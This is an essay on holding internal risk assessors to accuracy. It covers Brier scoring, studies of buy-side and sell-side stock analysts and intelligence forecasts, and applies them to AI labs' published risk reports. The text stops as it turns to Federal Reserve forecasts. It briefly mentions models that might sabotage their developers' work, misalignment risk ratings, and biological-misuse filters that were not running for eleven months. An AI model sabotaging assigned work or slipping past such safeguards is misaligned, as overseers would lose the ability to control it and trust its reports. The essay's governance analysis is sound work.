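# Why organisations keep inaccurate internal risk assessors, and what that means for AI labs

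## What would it mean to hold a risk assessor to accuracy?

An internal risk assessor is a person or team employed by an organisation to judge its risks, mainly for its own decision-makers. In a bank, a credit analyst estimates how likely a company is to default on a loan within the year, and a lending committee uses the estimate to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. An intelligence analyst judges whether a neighbouring state is about to invade, and ministers read the judgement before they move troops. At an AI lab, an assessor may judge whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, or could sabotage the work its developers give it. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of the AI lab Anthropic, in-house experts assess such risks and draft a report. The chief executive and a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer,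 then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do with its models.

A public forecaster may do the same sort of analysis as a bank's credit analyst, but outsiders see the forecaster's results. When a stockbroker's analyst publishes an estimate of a company's profits for next year, any client can compare it with rival brokers' estimates and, a year later, with the actual profits. The credit analyst's estimate goes into the bank's files, where few people outside the bank will ever check it. AI labs fall between these two cases. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some passages removed, but like other labs it reports on its own models, so readers can seldom compare its assessors with a rival's on the same model.

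### Measuring, comparing and attaching consequences

Holding a risk assessor to accuracy means measuring the assessor's forecasts against what happened, comparing the assessor with other forecasters, and attaching consequences to the result. The combined effect is *accuracy discipline*.

To measure an assessor's accuracy, an organisation needs forecasts that were written down in advance and can be checked later, such as "10% that this borrower misses a payment by December". Somebody then records what happened, and over time the forecasts and outcomes form a track record. Some forecasts can never be checked. If a bank turns a borrower away on the analyst's advice, nobody learns whether the loan would have gone bad.

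A manager can learn little from a score on its own, because some questions, such as whether it will rain in a desert, are easier than others. The manager needs to compare it with the scores of other people who answered the same questions, or at least with the score from a simple rule, such as always quoting the long-run frequency. An assessor's record can affect pay, promotion or dismissal, but the consequences can also be milder. For example, a minister who knows that one analyst has been right more often than another can give the more accurate analyst's next warning more weight.

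An organisation can score its forecasters' accuracy without acting on the results. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described a trial at the United States Weather Bureau, where he worked. For several months, the Bureau had scored experimental forecasts of rain and snow that members of one section made for six-hour periods. Some people objected to the scoring, which Brier attributed mostly to misunderstanding or to disillusionment at how seldom anyone could forecast rain with much confidence. He doesn't mention the Bureau ranking the members or using the scores to decide anyone's pay or post. Perhaps nobody intended the trial to go that far. But a bank could compute the same scores for its credit analysts, file them, and keep promoting whoever writes the most persuasive memos.

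A manager can also impose consequences without measuring accuracy, by dismissing an analyst after one bad surprise when the manager has kept no record of the analyst's forecasts. An event given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so the manager can't tell from a single outcome whether the analyst had poor judgement or bad luck.

Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it kept to its policy's main commitments. The review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewers could find that Anthropic had followed every step in a year when the risk assessment was badly wrong.

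### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen. Brier checked this for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. When they put it below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. Their forecasts were clearly informative, since it rained more often as their percentages rose, but their high probabilities were too high, and Brier advised adjusting their probability scale.

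The score that now carries Brier's name is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take ten events, each given 10%, one of which happens. Each of the nine that do not happen adds 0.1² = 0.01, and the one that does adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 0.90, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.09. Someone who answers 50% every time misses by 0.5 on every event and scores 0.25, whatever happens. (Brier's original scale runs from 0 to 2, because he added the gap for "rain" to the gap for "no rain". Halving his figures gives the modern ones.)

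Calibration alone is not enough for a very good score. The forecaster who gives 10% to all ten events is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help a bank decide which of ten borrowers to refuse. Suppose a better analyst narrows the risk to two borrowers, giving each a 50% chance of default and the other eight 0%, and one of the two defaults. This analyst is also calibrated, and scores (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 10 = 0.05.

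Splitting the Brier score into two penalties shows where the improvement comes from. Forecasts are first grouped by the probability stated. A group's calibration penalty is the squared gap between that probability and the frequency with which the events happened. Its sorting penalty is that frequency multiplied by one minus itself, which is large when the group mixes events that happen with events that do not. The Brier score is the sum of the two penalties, each averaged over all the forecasts.

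| Forecasts for ten events, one of which happens | Calibration penalty | Sorting penalty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for all ten | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 50% for all ten | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0% for all ten | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% for two, including the one that happens; 0% for eight | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Only the last forecaster has told the events apart. Brier made the same point with ten real forecasts of rain, which fell on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts, which varied, scored about 0.095.

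Brier also wanted a score that forecasters could not game. He complained that under other schemes a forecaster could find it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. With squared gaps, forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe. A person who believes the chance is *p* and states *q* can expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule.

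The reward for honesty can be small, though. Someone who believes the risk is 10% expects a penalty of 0.09 for saying so and 0.10 for saying 0%, and over ten events luck can easily outweigh that difference. If the events are independent and 10% is right for each, there is about a 35% chance that none of them happens, in which case someone who said 0% every time gets a perfect score. The problem grows as events become rarer, which makes forecasts of disasters especially hard to score.

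### Random error, bias and vagueness

Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans, each with a true 10% chance of default. One analyst arbitrarily estimates 5% for half of them and 15% for the rest, while a colleague estimates 5% for them all. Both are five points off on every loan, so both can expect the same Brier score, 0.0925. But the first analyst's estimates imply 100 defaults in total, which is about what the bank will see. The colleague's imply only 50, so a bank that relies on them will set aside half the money it needs.

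The scatter is random error, which the bank can reduce by averaging the estimates of several analysts, because their errors partly cancel. The colleague's figures show bias. Averaging doesn't reduce bias if all the analysts err in the same direction, which is a reasonable fear when they all work for a firm that earns its money by lending. To detect bias, the bank has to look at the direction of the errors as well as their size.

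Consistent error in one direction does not by itself prove a motive. Brier's forecasters overstated the chance of rain, and it is hard to see what they gained by it. Anyone who alleges bias in a *convenient* direction has to show that the error tracks the organisation's interest, for instance that an analyst underestimates risk more on the loans that bring the bank the largest fees.

An assessor can also avoid ever being proved wrong by making only claims that events couldn't contradict. The usual way is to give a verbal risk rating, such as "very low", without a probability. AI labs use such ratings widely in their publications.

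A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic has one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, lists twelve companies that do, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. For example, a model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI has committed not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A risk report is a lab's periodic account of how much catastrophic risk its models pose and why. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s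 RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research centre on AI governance, welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports "still largely rely on self-reporting".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says in its headings that expected harm from known misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions) "is low", and that misalignment that is severe, pervasive and so far undetected is "very unlikely". A year without a catastrophe would be almost as likely if the risk were one in twenty as if it were one in a million.

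Even a change of wording is hard to interpret. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". A probability before and after would have shown readers how much the added uncertainty changed Anthropic's estimate.

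The same report also corrects an old judgement, which is rarer. Anthropic had discovered that its filters against biological-weapons misuse had not run on its contractors' traffic for eleven months. The Next Web reported that the company now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, rather than the "very low" it published at the time. Anthropic deserves credit for rechecking its own judgement, but the correction doesn't measure accuracy, because it replaces one phrase with another and nobody can compute a score from either. A single correction also can't show whether the February rating was an isolated mistake or part of a pattern of optimism.

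Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make standardised claims about safety that can be "cleanly verified or falsified".

Labs can reasonably object to putting a precise figure, such as 0.3%, on the risk of AI catastrophe. There is no long record of such catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so the figure may imply knowledge that nobody has. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they leave flexibility while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. The objection is weaker against a range, and weaker still against forecasts that can be checked within months, such as whether outside testers will break a particular safeguard by a given date.

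Rulings on capability thresholds are somewhat easier to check than risk ratings, because a threshold describes something a model can or cannot do. A track record would need a separate entry for each, since an assessor could be right about the danger and wrong about the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Threshold rulings also involve plenty of judgement. When Anthropic (2026) ruled in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it conceded that ruling this out with confidence required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

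Are assessors inside organisations held to accuracy less strictly than forecasters who publish? If so, is that also true of the risk teams at AI labs, whose work is partly public but whose claims are often too vague to score? Stock analysts are a good place to start, because those who work privately for investment firms often forecast the same companies' profits as those who publish. In the best-known study, the private analysts' forecasts were less accurate.

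## Are in-house stock analysts less accurate than public ones?

Stock analysts forecast companies' profits and advise investors on which shares to buy. Sell-side analysts work for brokers and investment banks, which send the research to clients. Buy-side analysts work for investment firms, such as mutual funds and pension funds, and only their own firm's fund managers read their research. Both kinds forecast annual earnings per share, so their records concern routine profits, not disasters.

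There was good reason to expect the private (buy-side) analysts to do better, because they had no investment banking fees to protect. Investment banks earn fees from companies their analysts write about, and US regulators alleged that those fees made the analysts too optimistic. A settlement in 2003 limited the fees' influence on research.

### The gap at one investment firm

*Buy-Side vs. Sell-Side Analysts' Earnings Forecasts* (Groysberg, Healy and Chapman, 2008) tested this expectation with the private reports of a large, unnamed American investment firm. The firm ranked in the top ten of its industry and relied heavily on its own research. The paper compared annual earnings forecasts by the firm's analysts from July 1997 to December 2004 with sell-side forecasts from I/B/E/S, a commercial database.

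The private analysts' forecasts were higher and less accurate. On average, they exceeded the sell-side forecasts by 8 to 16% of the company's actual earnings. Their average absolute error, which counts a miss the same in either direction, was larger by 11 to 15% of actual earnings. The gap in median error was smaller, at 4 to 11% of actual earnings, so some very poor forecasts probably raised the averages. Noble (2008), in *Sell-side analysts more accurate than buy-side*, reported that for a company earning $2 a share, the private analysts missed by 21 cents more than the sell side when forecasting up to three months ahead, and by 30 cents more when forecasting over 18 months ahead.

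The gap remained after the authors allowed for differences in the analysts' experience, specialisation and coverage. They also tested several other explanations:

- **Thin staffing.** The firm had fewer analysts than many brokers, but the results did not change when the authors compared it only with brokers of similar size and breadth.
- **Dropped companies.** An analyst who stops covering a struggling company, instead of issuing a gloomy forecast, leaves mostly cheerful forecasts on file. But the private analysts were also more optimistic about stocks they had only just begun to cover.
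- **Poor recruits.** The analysts whom the firm hired from brokers had not been weak forecasters there. Their forecasts got worse after they joined.
- **A badly run firm.** The authors found no sign that the firm performed poorly. According to Noble, its share funds had better average ratings than those of other top-ten firms over one, three and five years, though not over ten.

The gap is more puzzling because the firm's managers evidently did well for their investors even though their own analysts misjudged companies' profits.

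### How much can keeping weak forecasters explain?

Brokers were less likely than the investment firm to keep analysts whose forecasts had been poor the year before. Groysberg and colleagues calculated that this difference accounted for roughly a third of the extra optimism among the firm's analysts and a fifth of their extra error. This is the retention effect, the part of an accuracy gap that exists because one organisation keeps weak forecasters whom another would lose.

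A made-up example shows why the effect is modest. Suppose two firms each employ 100 analysts. Half are good, with an average error of 10%, and half are weak, with an average error of 14%, so both firms start with an average error of 12%. Each year firm A loses 20% of its weak analysts and 10% of its good ones, while firm B loses 10% of each. Both firms replace everyone who leaves, and half the recruits are weak.

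Firm B's average error stays at 12%, because it loses and hires good and weak analysts in equal numbers. In the first year firm A loses ten weak analysts and five good ones. It hires 15 people, of whom 7.5 on average are weak, so its weak analysts fall from 50 to 47.5. The number keeps falling until the firm has about 33 weak analysts and 67 good ones. It then loses and hires about 6.7 of each a year, so the mix stops changing. Its average error is then (67 × 10% + 33 × 14%) ÷ 100, or about 11.3%.

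So in the long run, losing weak analysts at twice the rate of good ones cuts the average error by only 0.7 percentage points. After five years, firm A has achieved only a little over half of that reduction. Even if it lost 40% of its weak analysts every year, its average error would settle at 10.8%, because half of its recruits would still be weak. The example also assumes that weak analysts are always weak. If some of last year's worst forecasters were merely unlucky, a firm gains less by losing them.

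In the real comparison, a fifth of a 21-cent gap is about 4 cents, which leaves 17 cents to explain.

A lack of comparison may explain part of the remainder. Until shortly before the 2008 paper, the investment firm did not measure its analysts against the sell side, whereas brokers regularly compared theirs with rivals'. Healy told Institutional Investor, a finance magazine, that performance is harder to measure on the buy side, so firms there are more likely to keep inaccurate analysts. He also thought the buy side could learn from how brokers manage their analysts and from the competition among them. This explanation is plausible, but we cannot tell from a single firm that made no such comparison how much difference one would have made.

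The recruits whose forecasts got worse are better evidence that something about the workplace mattered, because the same people made the forecasts before and after the move. But if the firm tended to hire analysts just after an unusually good run, their accuracy would probably have slipped wherever they went. The move also changed much more than how closely anyone checked their forecasts. The firm's reports were typically two pages long and far less thorough than brokers'. Paul Gardner, a portfolio manager at a small Toronto firm who does his own research, told Noble that he might spend 20 minutes a year on a large Canadian telecoms company such as Telus.

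Brokers' analysts may also have had better information. In October 2000 a US rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure barred companies from giving important information privately to selected people. Afterwards the in-house analysts' extra optimism fell sharply and, by Noble's account, their errors shrank. We would expect the gap to narrow if brokers' analysts had been relying on private conversations with company managers. But the errors had begun to shrink by 1999, and the stock market was turbulent after 2000, so Groysberg and colleagues were cautious about attributing the change to the rule.

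### What the firm paid its analysts for

Perhaps the private analysts forecast profits badly because they weren't paid to do it well. *The Stock Selection and Performance of Buy-Side Analysts* (Groysberg, Healy and colleagues, 2012) describes the bonus scheme at the same firm. Half of an analyst's bonus depended on how shares performed after the analyst rated them a "buy" or "strong buy", and the other half depended on ratings from the firm's fund managers. The firm didn't directly reward accurate profit forecasts, although an accurate forecaster might have earned better ratings from the fund managers.

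The private analysts' buy recommendations also did worse, beating the market by 2.3% a year against 8.2% for the average of 85 sell-side firms. At least part of this gap seems to reflect company size rather than skill at picking shares. The private analysts recommended much larger companies, worth $9.1 billion on average against $1.3 billion. This was probably deliberate, since a big fund cannot easily trade a small company's shares without moving the price. Small companies that only the sell side covered did especially well in those years, and sell-side buy recommendations on them beat the market by 12.3% a year.

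A standard adjustment for risk reduced the gap in returns to 3.8 percentage points. Adjusting for company size as well reduced it to 2.3 points, which was no longer statistically significant. On stocks that both sides covered, the private analysts' buy recommendations beat the market by 2.3% a year, while the sell-side analysts' recommendations beat it by 3.2%. That difference was not statistically significant either.

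The private analysts therefore did clearly worse at forecasting profits, which earned them no direct reward. Their share recommendations, which earned them half their bonus, were not clearly worse. This is a serious objection to treating the 2008 result as evidence of bad analysts or a careless employer. An investment firm makes money by owning the right shares, so it may not much mind if an analyst's profit forecast is 20 cents too high. The analysts also do not seem to have been optimists by temperament, since they gave "buy" or "strong buy" ratings in 44% of their recommendations, against 56% on the sell side, even though their profit forecasts were higher.

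Still, the evidence that accuracy followed pay is weaker than it looks. Groysberg and colleagues note that the returns on sell-side analysts' recommendations seem to have had little direct effect on their bonuses or job moves. If pay determined accuracy, the private analysts should have picked shares better than the sell-side analysts, but they didn't. Shares the private analysts rated "hold" beat the market by 5.7% a year and did better than those they rated "buy".

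The tests could also have missed a real difference. Among 27 analysts who had worked both for brokers and for the investment firm, buy recommendations beat the market by 4.7% a year while they were at brokers and trailed it by 2.0% while they were at the firm. Even that difference was not statistically significant, because there were so few analysts and share prices are so erratic. Share prices are also much harder to predict than profits, because they already reflect most of what analysts know, so two groups can look equally good at picking shares because neither can beat the market by much.

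I think a poor score on a figure that an employer barely uses is weak evidence that its analysts are bad at their jobs, whatever else it pays them to do.

### What happens to public analysts who are wrong

The comparison with brokers assumes that public forecasters are penalised for inaccuracy, and to some extent they are. *Does Forecast Accuracy Matter to Security Analysts?* (Mikhail, Walther and Willis, 1999) found that analysts were more likely to leave their jobs if their forecasts were less accurate than their peers'. Neither their absolute accuracy nor the profitability of their share recommendations made a difference. Employers apparently judged analysts against others facing similar difficulties. Pandit, Willis and Zhou (2012) also found that analysts with relatively accurate earnings forecasts were less likely to leave.

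In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Hong and Kubik followed careers more closely, using records of about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokers from 1983 to 2000. They scored everyone who forecast a given company's earnings in a given year by rank, from 100 for the most accurate to 0 for the least, and averaged each analyst's scores over three years. They then tracked moves between the ten or so most prestigious brokers and the rest. In a typical year, 7.8% of experienced analysts at prestigious brokers moved down and 2.7% of those elsewhere moved up. The table shows how those chances changed for analysts with extreme records.

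| Analyst's record over three years | Chance of moving down | Chance of moving up |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate tenth | 62% higher | 52% lower |
| Most accurate tenth | 32% lower (not statistically significant) | 41% higher |
| Most optimistic tenth, at a given accuracy | 38% lower | 90% higher |

Brokers also seem to have penalised inaccurate analysts they kept on. Among analysts who stayed with the same broker, those with poor records were over 20% more likely to lose coverage of a stock that many other analysts followed. Hong and Kubik doubt that brokers tracked the accuracy of earnings forecasts directly. They think brokers more likely judged analysts' general skill at valuing companies, which the forecasts partly reflect. A reputation for good earnings forecasts also helped analysts with clients. It was one of the main things that won votes when a trade magazine polled fund managers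 each year on the best analysts.

The bottom row of the table covers optimists, meaning analysts whose forecasts usually exceed the average of other analysts' forecasts for the same company. At a given level of accuracy, optimists did much better in their careers, and the boost to their chance of moving up was about twice what the most accurate analysts got. Hong and Kubik's explanation is that optimists help brokers sell shares, which brings in trading commissions and banking business.

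Accuracy also mattered less when a broker had more at stake. Some analysts covered companies whose shares their employer had recently helped sell to the public. The more such companies an analyst covered, the less a poor forecasting record raised their chance of moving down. Accuracy mattered less in the late 1990s too, when share prices were soaring. Until 1995, being in the least accurate tenth added about 8 percentage points to an analyst's chance of moving down, but from 1996 to 2000 it added less than 5. These estimates probably rest on at most a couple of hundred moves in each direction, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Overall, public analysts had career incentives to be both accurate and optimistic.

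Yet the private analysts in the 2008 comparison were even more optimistic than the public ones. Public analysts had career rewards for optimism, but their forecasts were no worse than those from a firm with no shares to sell.

#### Pleasing the companies

Analysts' accuracy may partly have been a reward for pleasing managers. *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts’ Access to Management* (Ke and Yu, 2006) studied analysts whose forecasts start the year too high and end it slightly too low. Suppose a company will earn $2.00 a share. The analyst forecasts $2.20 early in the year, which supports the share price, then cuts the forecast to $1.98 just before the results, so the company appears to beat expectations. Both steps benefit managers who want to sell their own shares after the announcement.

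Using data from 1983 to June 2000, Ke and Yu found that analysts who did this more often made more accurate final forecasts than their rivals and were less likely to lose their jobs. They argue that managers rewarded these analysts with private information. As this explanation would predict, the link was generally stronger at companies where managers had been selling many shares or profits were hard to predict. It also held at brokers with no investment banking business, so banking fees cannot be the whole cause. But Ke and Yu could not observe the private conversations, and analysts with good sources may have produced the same pattern without trying to please anyone.

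Other research suggests that public analysts gain from good relations with companies. *It's Showtime* (2015) reports that after brokers closed, their analysts found new jobs faster if they had usually been among the first to ask questions on companies' earnings calls, a sign of good access to managers. Sell-side employers seemed to value those connections, but buy-side employers did not. Companies also beat earnings forecasts by a small margin much more often than they miss by one. *Are Analyst Forecast Errors Really Kinky?*, by Barth, Landsman and colleagues, attributes about two-thirds of this imbalance to analysts who hold their earnings forecasts down while signalling better news through their share recommendations and price targets.

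If Ke and Yu are right, sell-side analysts were more accurate partly because they had access to company managers that private analysts could not gain in the same way, since managers get no benefit from a forecast that investors never see. Publishing forecasts would then have improved accuracy partly by letting analysts do managers a favour in return for access, as well as by exposing the analysts' mistakes. Sell-side analysts' habit of making their last forecasts too low would also make private analysts look optimistic by comparison just before results came out. It can't explain why private analysts were more optimistic at longer range, when sell-side analysts trying to please managers would have been forecasting too high.

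#### Leaving is not the same as being fired

Researchers seldom know why an analyst left a job, so Ke and Yu counted analysts as fired if they moved from a large broker to a small one or disappeared permanently from the forecast database. By that definition, brokers fired about 15% of analysts a year, but nearly all of those had disappeared from the database. Only about 1% of analysts moved to a smaller broker.

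This may help to explain why Hong and Kubik found that analysts who were more optimistic than their peers had better careers, while Ke and Yu mention in a footnote that such analysts were more likely to be fired. Both findings could be correct, because Hong and Kubik studied moves between brokers, while Ke and Yu mostly studied analysts disappearing from the data.

In *Navigating Wall Street*, Cen, Ornthanalai and Schiller (2017) used LinkedIn and similar sources to trace 1,825 analysts who had disappeared from the database between 2007 and 2013. They found that 32% had gone straight to buy-side firms. These analysts had been no less accurate than those who stayed, and the ones who joined hedge funds or private equity firms had been more accurate, so the move to the buy side was probably a promotion for many.

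The true share may be lower than 32%, because that figure covers only the 56% of leavers who could be traced, and someone who leaves for a good job is probably easier to find online. If none of the untraced analysts went to the buy side, the share would be 18%. *When Public Information Goes Private* (2025), a similar study that extended the data to 2016, found that about 25% of traced leavers went to the buy side. Their accuracy was again similar to or better than that of their peers.

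These findings make disappearance a poor measure of dismissal, but they don't undermine the idea that public analysts suffer for being wrong. In the data from Cen and colleagues, the least accurate 5% of analysts were 3.6 percentage points more likely than others to disappear. Excluding analysts who had moved to the buy side strengthened the link between inaccuracy and disappearance. Disappearance may also be a better measure of dismissal in the older studies, since buy-side jobs multiplied after 2000.

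The retention effect raises a broker's average accuracy when a weak forecaster leaves, whether the analyst was forced out or chose to go. But anyone who wants to credit the broker's management for the improvement has to show that it forced weak forecasters out.

### Does the gap exist at other investment firms?

The 2008 result comes from one firm that agreed to share its records. Its analysts had the same bosses, the same bonus scheme and perhaps the same view of the economy, so we can't treat each analyst's errors as an independent test of private research. Groysberg and colleagues also interviewed analysts and research directors at competing firms, who described similar ways of reviewing and rewarding analysts. This makes it less likely that the firm was unusual, but the interviews didn't measure how accurate the competitors' forecasts were.

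They also surveyed analysts at many firms in 2005 and 2006, asking each for recommendations on three large companies. Of the 967 who replied, about a third worked on the buy side. Over the following year, buy-side analysts' picks beat the market by 1.4% and sell-side analysts' picks by 2.3%. After the adjustment for risk, the buy side was very slightly ahead. Neither difference was statistically significant. Only 19% of the analysts they approached replied, and those with poor records may have been less likely to. The survey supports the finding that buy-side analysts are about as good as sell-side analysts at recommending large companies, but it didn't cover profit forecasts.

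Hobbs and Singh (2015), in *A comparison of buy-side and sell-side analysts*, used a much broader sample, covering US investment institutions with more than $100 million in securities from 1994 to 2009. Shares that sell-side analysts had upgraded did well in the same quarter, while the shares that institutions bought did badly, particularly when the institutions traded against sell-side advice. Even the best tenth of institutions performed poorly. But Hobbs and Singh had no private research to examine, so they assumed that when an institution bought a share, its analysts had recommended it. A fund manager who ignored good advice would therefore have made the analysts look bad.

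Other studies that Hobbs and Singh review reach different conclusions. One study of a single firm found that the trades its own analysts prompted earned the highest returns. Another, with a broader sample, found that sell-side recommendations were profitable and that fund managers' trades roughly matched the market after adjusting for risk.

*When Public Information Goes Private* is more informative about whether investment firms listen to their analysts. In the two years after a firm hired a sell-side analyst, its holdings of the shares that analyst used to cover rose by about 24%. The increase was larger when the analyst had a more accurate record or had been more optimistic. Yet the firms' overall returns did not improve. So investment firms do act on what their analysts know, at least when the analysts are new, and may give some weight to their past accuracy.

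None of these broader studies compares private profit forecasts with public ones, so they can't confirm or overturn the accuracy gap Groysberg, Healy and Chapman found. A convincing replication would need private forecasts from several investment firms, including some that score their analysts against the sell side and some that don't.

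## Does the same gap appear in governments, banks and other firms?

Governments, central banks, commercial banks and a few large companies also make forecasts for their own use. Researchers have compared some of these forecasts with what happened or with outside forecasts. Several of the in-house forecasters did as well as outsiders, and one group did better for decades.

### Intelligence analysts

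Friedman and Zeckhauser note in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the US intelligence community does not systematically check how accurate its estimates are. Analysts rarely state numerical probabilities, agencies do not routinely record what happened, and some people in the profession may fear the results of such a check.

One exception was a prediction market that the US government ran on its classified network from 2010. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. For example, a contract might pay $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If it trades at 60 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 60%. The government's market used points instead of money, and it gave intelligence analysts clear feedback on their accuracy, which their ordinary work did not.

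#### Insiders against the public

Goldstein and colleagues compared this market with the Good Judgment Project, an academic team that collected forecasts from thousands of volunteers who had no access to secrets. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the project's commercial successor, report that the project's best methods were 34.7% more accurate than the market on 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, percentages like this seem to refer to a reduction in Brier score.

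The result doesn't separate the effect of the people from the effect of the method, although it helped to spread the idea that talented amateurs beat intelligence analysts by about 30%. The analysts traded in a market, while the volunteers stated probabilities directly. An algorithm then averaged the volunteers' forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and pushed the average towards 0% or 100%. The research consultancy Arb (2022) points out in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* that the volunteers also had a prediction market, which performed about as well as the analysts' market. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Goldstein and colleagues also chose the winning algorithm after seeing the results, although they replied that several others came within 2% of it.

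When both groups used the same method, the insiders were about as accurate as the outsiders. This is a little disappointing, since the insiders could read intercepted messages. The classified market may have had too few active traders to work well, and analysts may have traded on subjects far from their specialties. Because both groups received scores, the comparison can't show how scoring affects accuracy.

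#### Scored and unscored work inside the same agencies

A better test of scoring would compare scored and unscored forecasts from the same intelligence community. Stastny and Lehner (2018) came close to this in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*. They took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded intelligence reports and posted them as questions on the classified prediction market. The reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out", so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. Two or three of the analysts did this for most questions.

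On average, the reports gave about a 58% chance to what happened, while the market gave about 70% (average errors of 0.416 and 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1). Both overestimated how often events would occur. Of the 24 events that the reports seemed to rate as 60 to 80% likely, only a third happened, and the market did no better in that range.

The market's fresher information seems to explain little of the gap. Its questions opened at least 13 days after the reports came out, but when the readers updated the reports' implied forecasts using recent news, the average error fell only to 0.394, closing about a fifth of the gap. The market's lead was also smallest on the questions with the longest delay, where later news should have helped its traders most.

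The readers are a bigger problem. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, reanalysed the data and found that the reports appeared more accurate when their readers were better forecasters. The readers' own forecasts, made before they opened the reports, had an average Brier score of 0.194, almost the same as the market's 0.188. The forecasts they attributed to the reports scored worse, at 0.252. Mandel suspects that translating a whole report into one probability added errors that weren't in the reports.

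He lists other differences between the two groups. Analysts in the market had volunteered, chose their questions and decided when to update, so people who enjoyed forecasting and were good at it may have been overrepresented. Even if the gap is real, then, scoring may not have caused it.

Mandel's objection weakens the criticism of the analysts more than the criticism of their reports. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readers' interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more, and a minister would have had the same trouble interpreting the reports. Even if the author's private judgement is excellent, it may be of little use to anyone making a decision if trained analysts can't agree whether the report means 20% or 70%.

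#### A Canadian unit that wrote down numbers

One division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises senior officials, avoided this problem. Its 15 Middle East and Africa analysts attached numbers to their forecasts in internal drafts, such as 9 out of 10 for "almost certain", and removed the numbers from the finished reports. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 of these forecasts, made between 2005 and 2011, with what happened.

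The analysts did very well. Their forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, against 0.240 for someone who always predicted the overall frequency of events. Only 0.016 of the 0.074 came from poor calibration, and the other 0.058 came from imperfectly separating events that happened from those that didn't. Senior analysts were better at this separation than junior ones.

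When the analysts erred, they were usually too cautious. Mandel and Barnes cut the average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points by making the stated probabilities more extreme, for instance by changing 75% to 90% and 10% to 0%. They tested this correction on the same forecasts they had derived it from, so it would probably help less with new ones. The analysts were more cautious on questions that mattered more to policymakers, which suggests that they feared overstating their case.

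Nobody seems to have scored the analysts at the time, so scoring probably does not explain their good results. Two outside experts judged the outcomes for the study, and Mandel and Barnes note the "absence of systematic feedback" on forecasting quality. But the analysts had to state numbers, defend them to a manager and often consult colleagues, which may have been enough to make them careful.

The questions may also have been easy. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, note that 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead and that the analysts got more than half of them almost exactly right. "No" is usually a safe answer to a question such as whether two countries will go to war in the next six months. Tetlock and Mellers, who led the Good Judgment Project, add that its best teams had Brier scores similar to the analysts' over similar periods, but they warn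 against comparing scores on different questions.

About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague for the experts to judge clearly whether they had come true. Mandel and Barnes left these out of the main results, along with forecasts that had no number. Including the vague forecasts with partial credit raised the Brier score to 0.090, and treating the unnumbered ones as 50% raised it to 0.097, which is still good. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and again found them well calibrated but too cautious. It found no sign that easy topics were the main reason for the good results, since the reports' most prominent judgements were just as accurate as the others.

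### Central bank economists

The staff of the US Federal Reserve forecast inflation and growth before each meeting to set interest rates, and these forecasts stay secret for about five years. Private forecasters sell theirs to clients, who can compare them with rivals' forecasts and switch. If publicity and competition made forecasters accurate, private forecasts should be more accurate than the Fed's.

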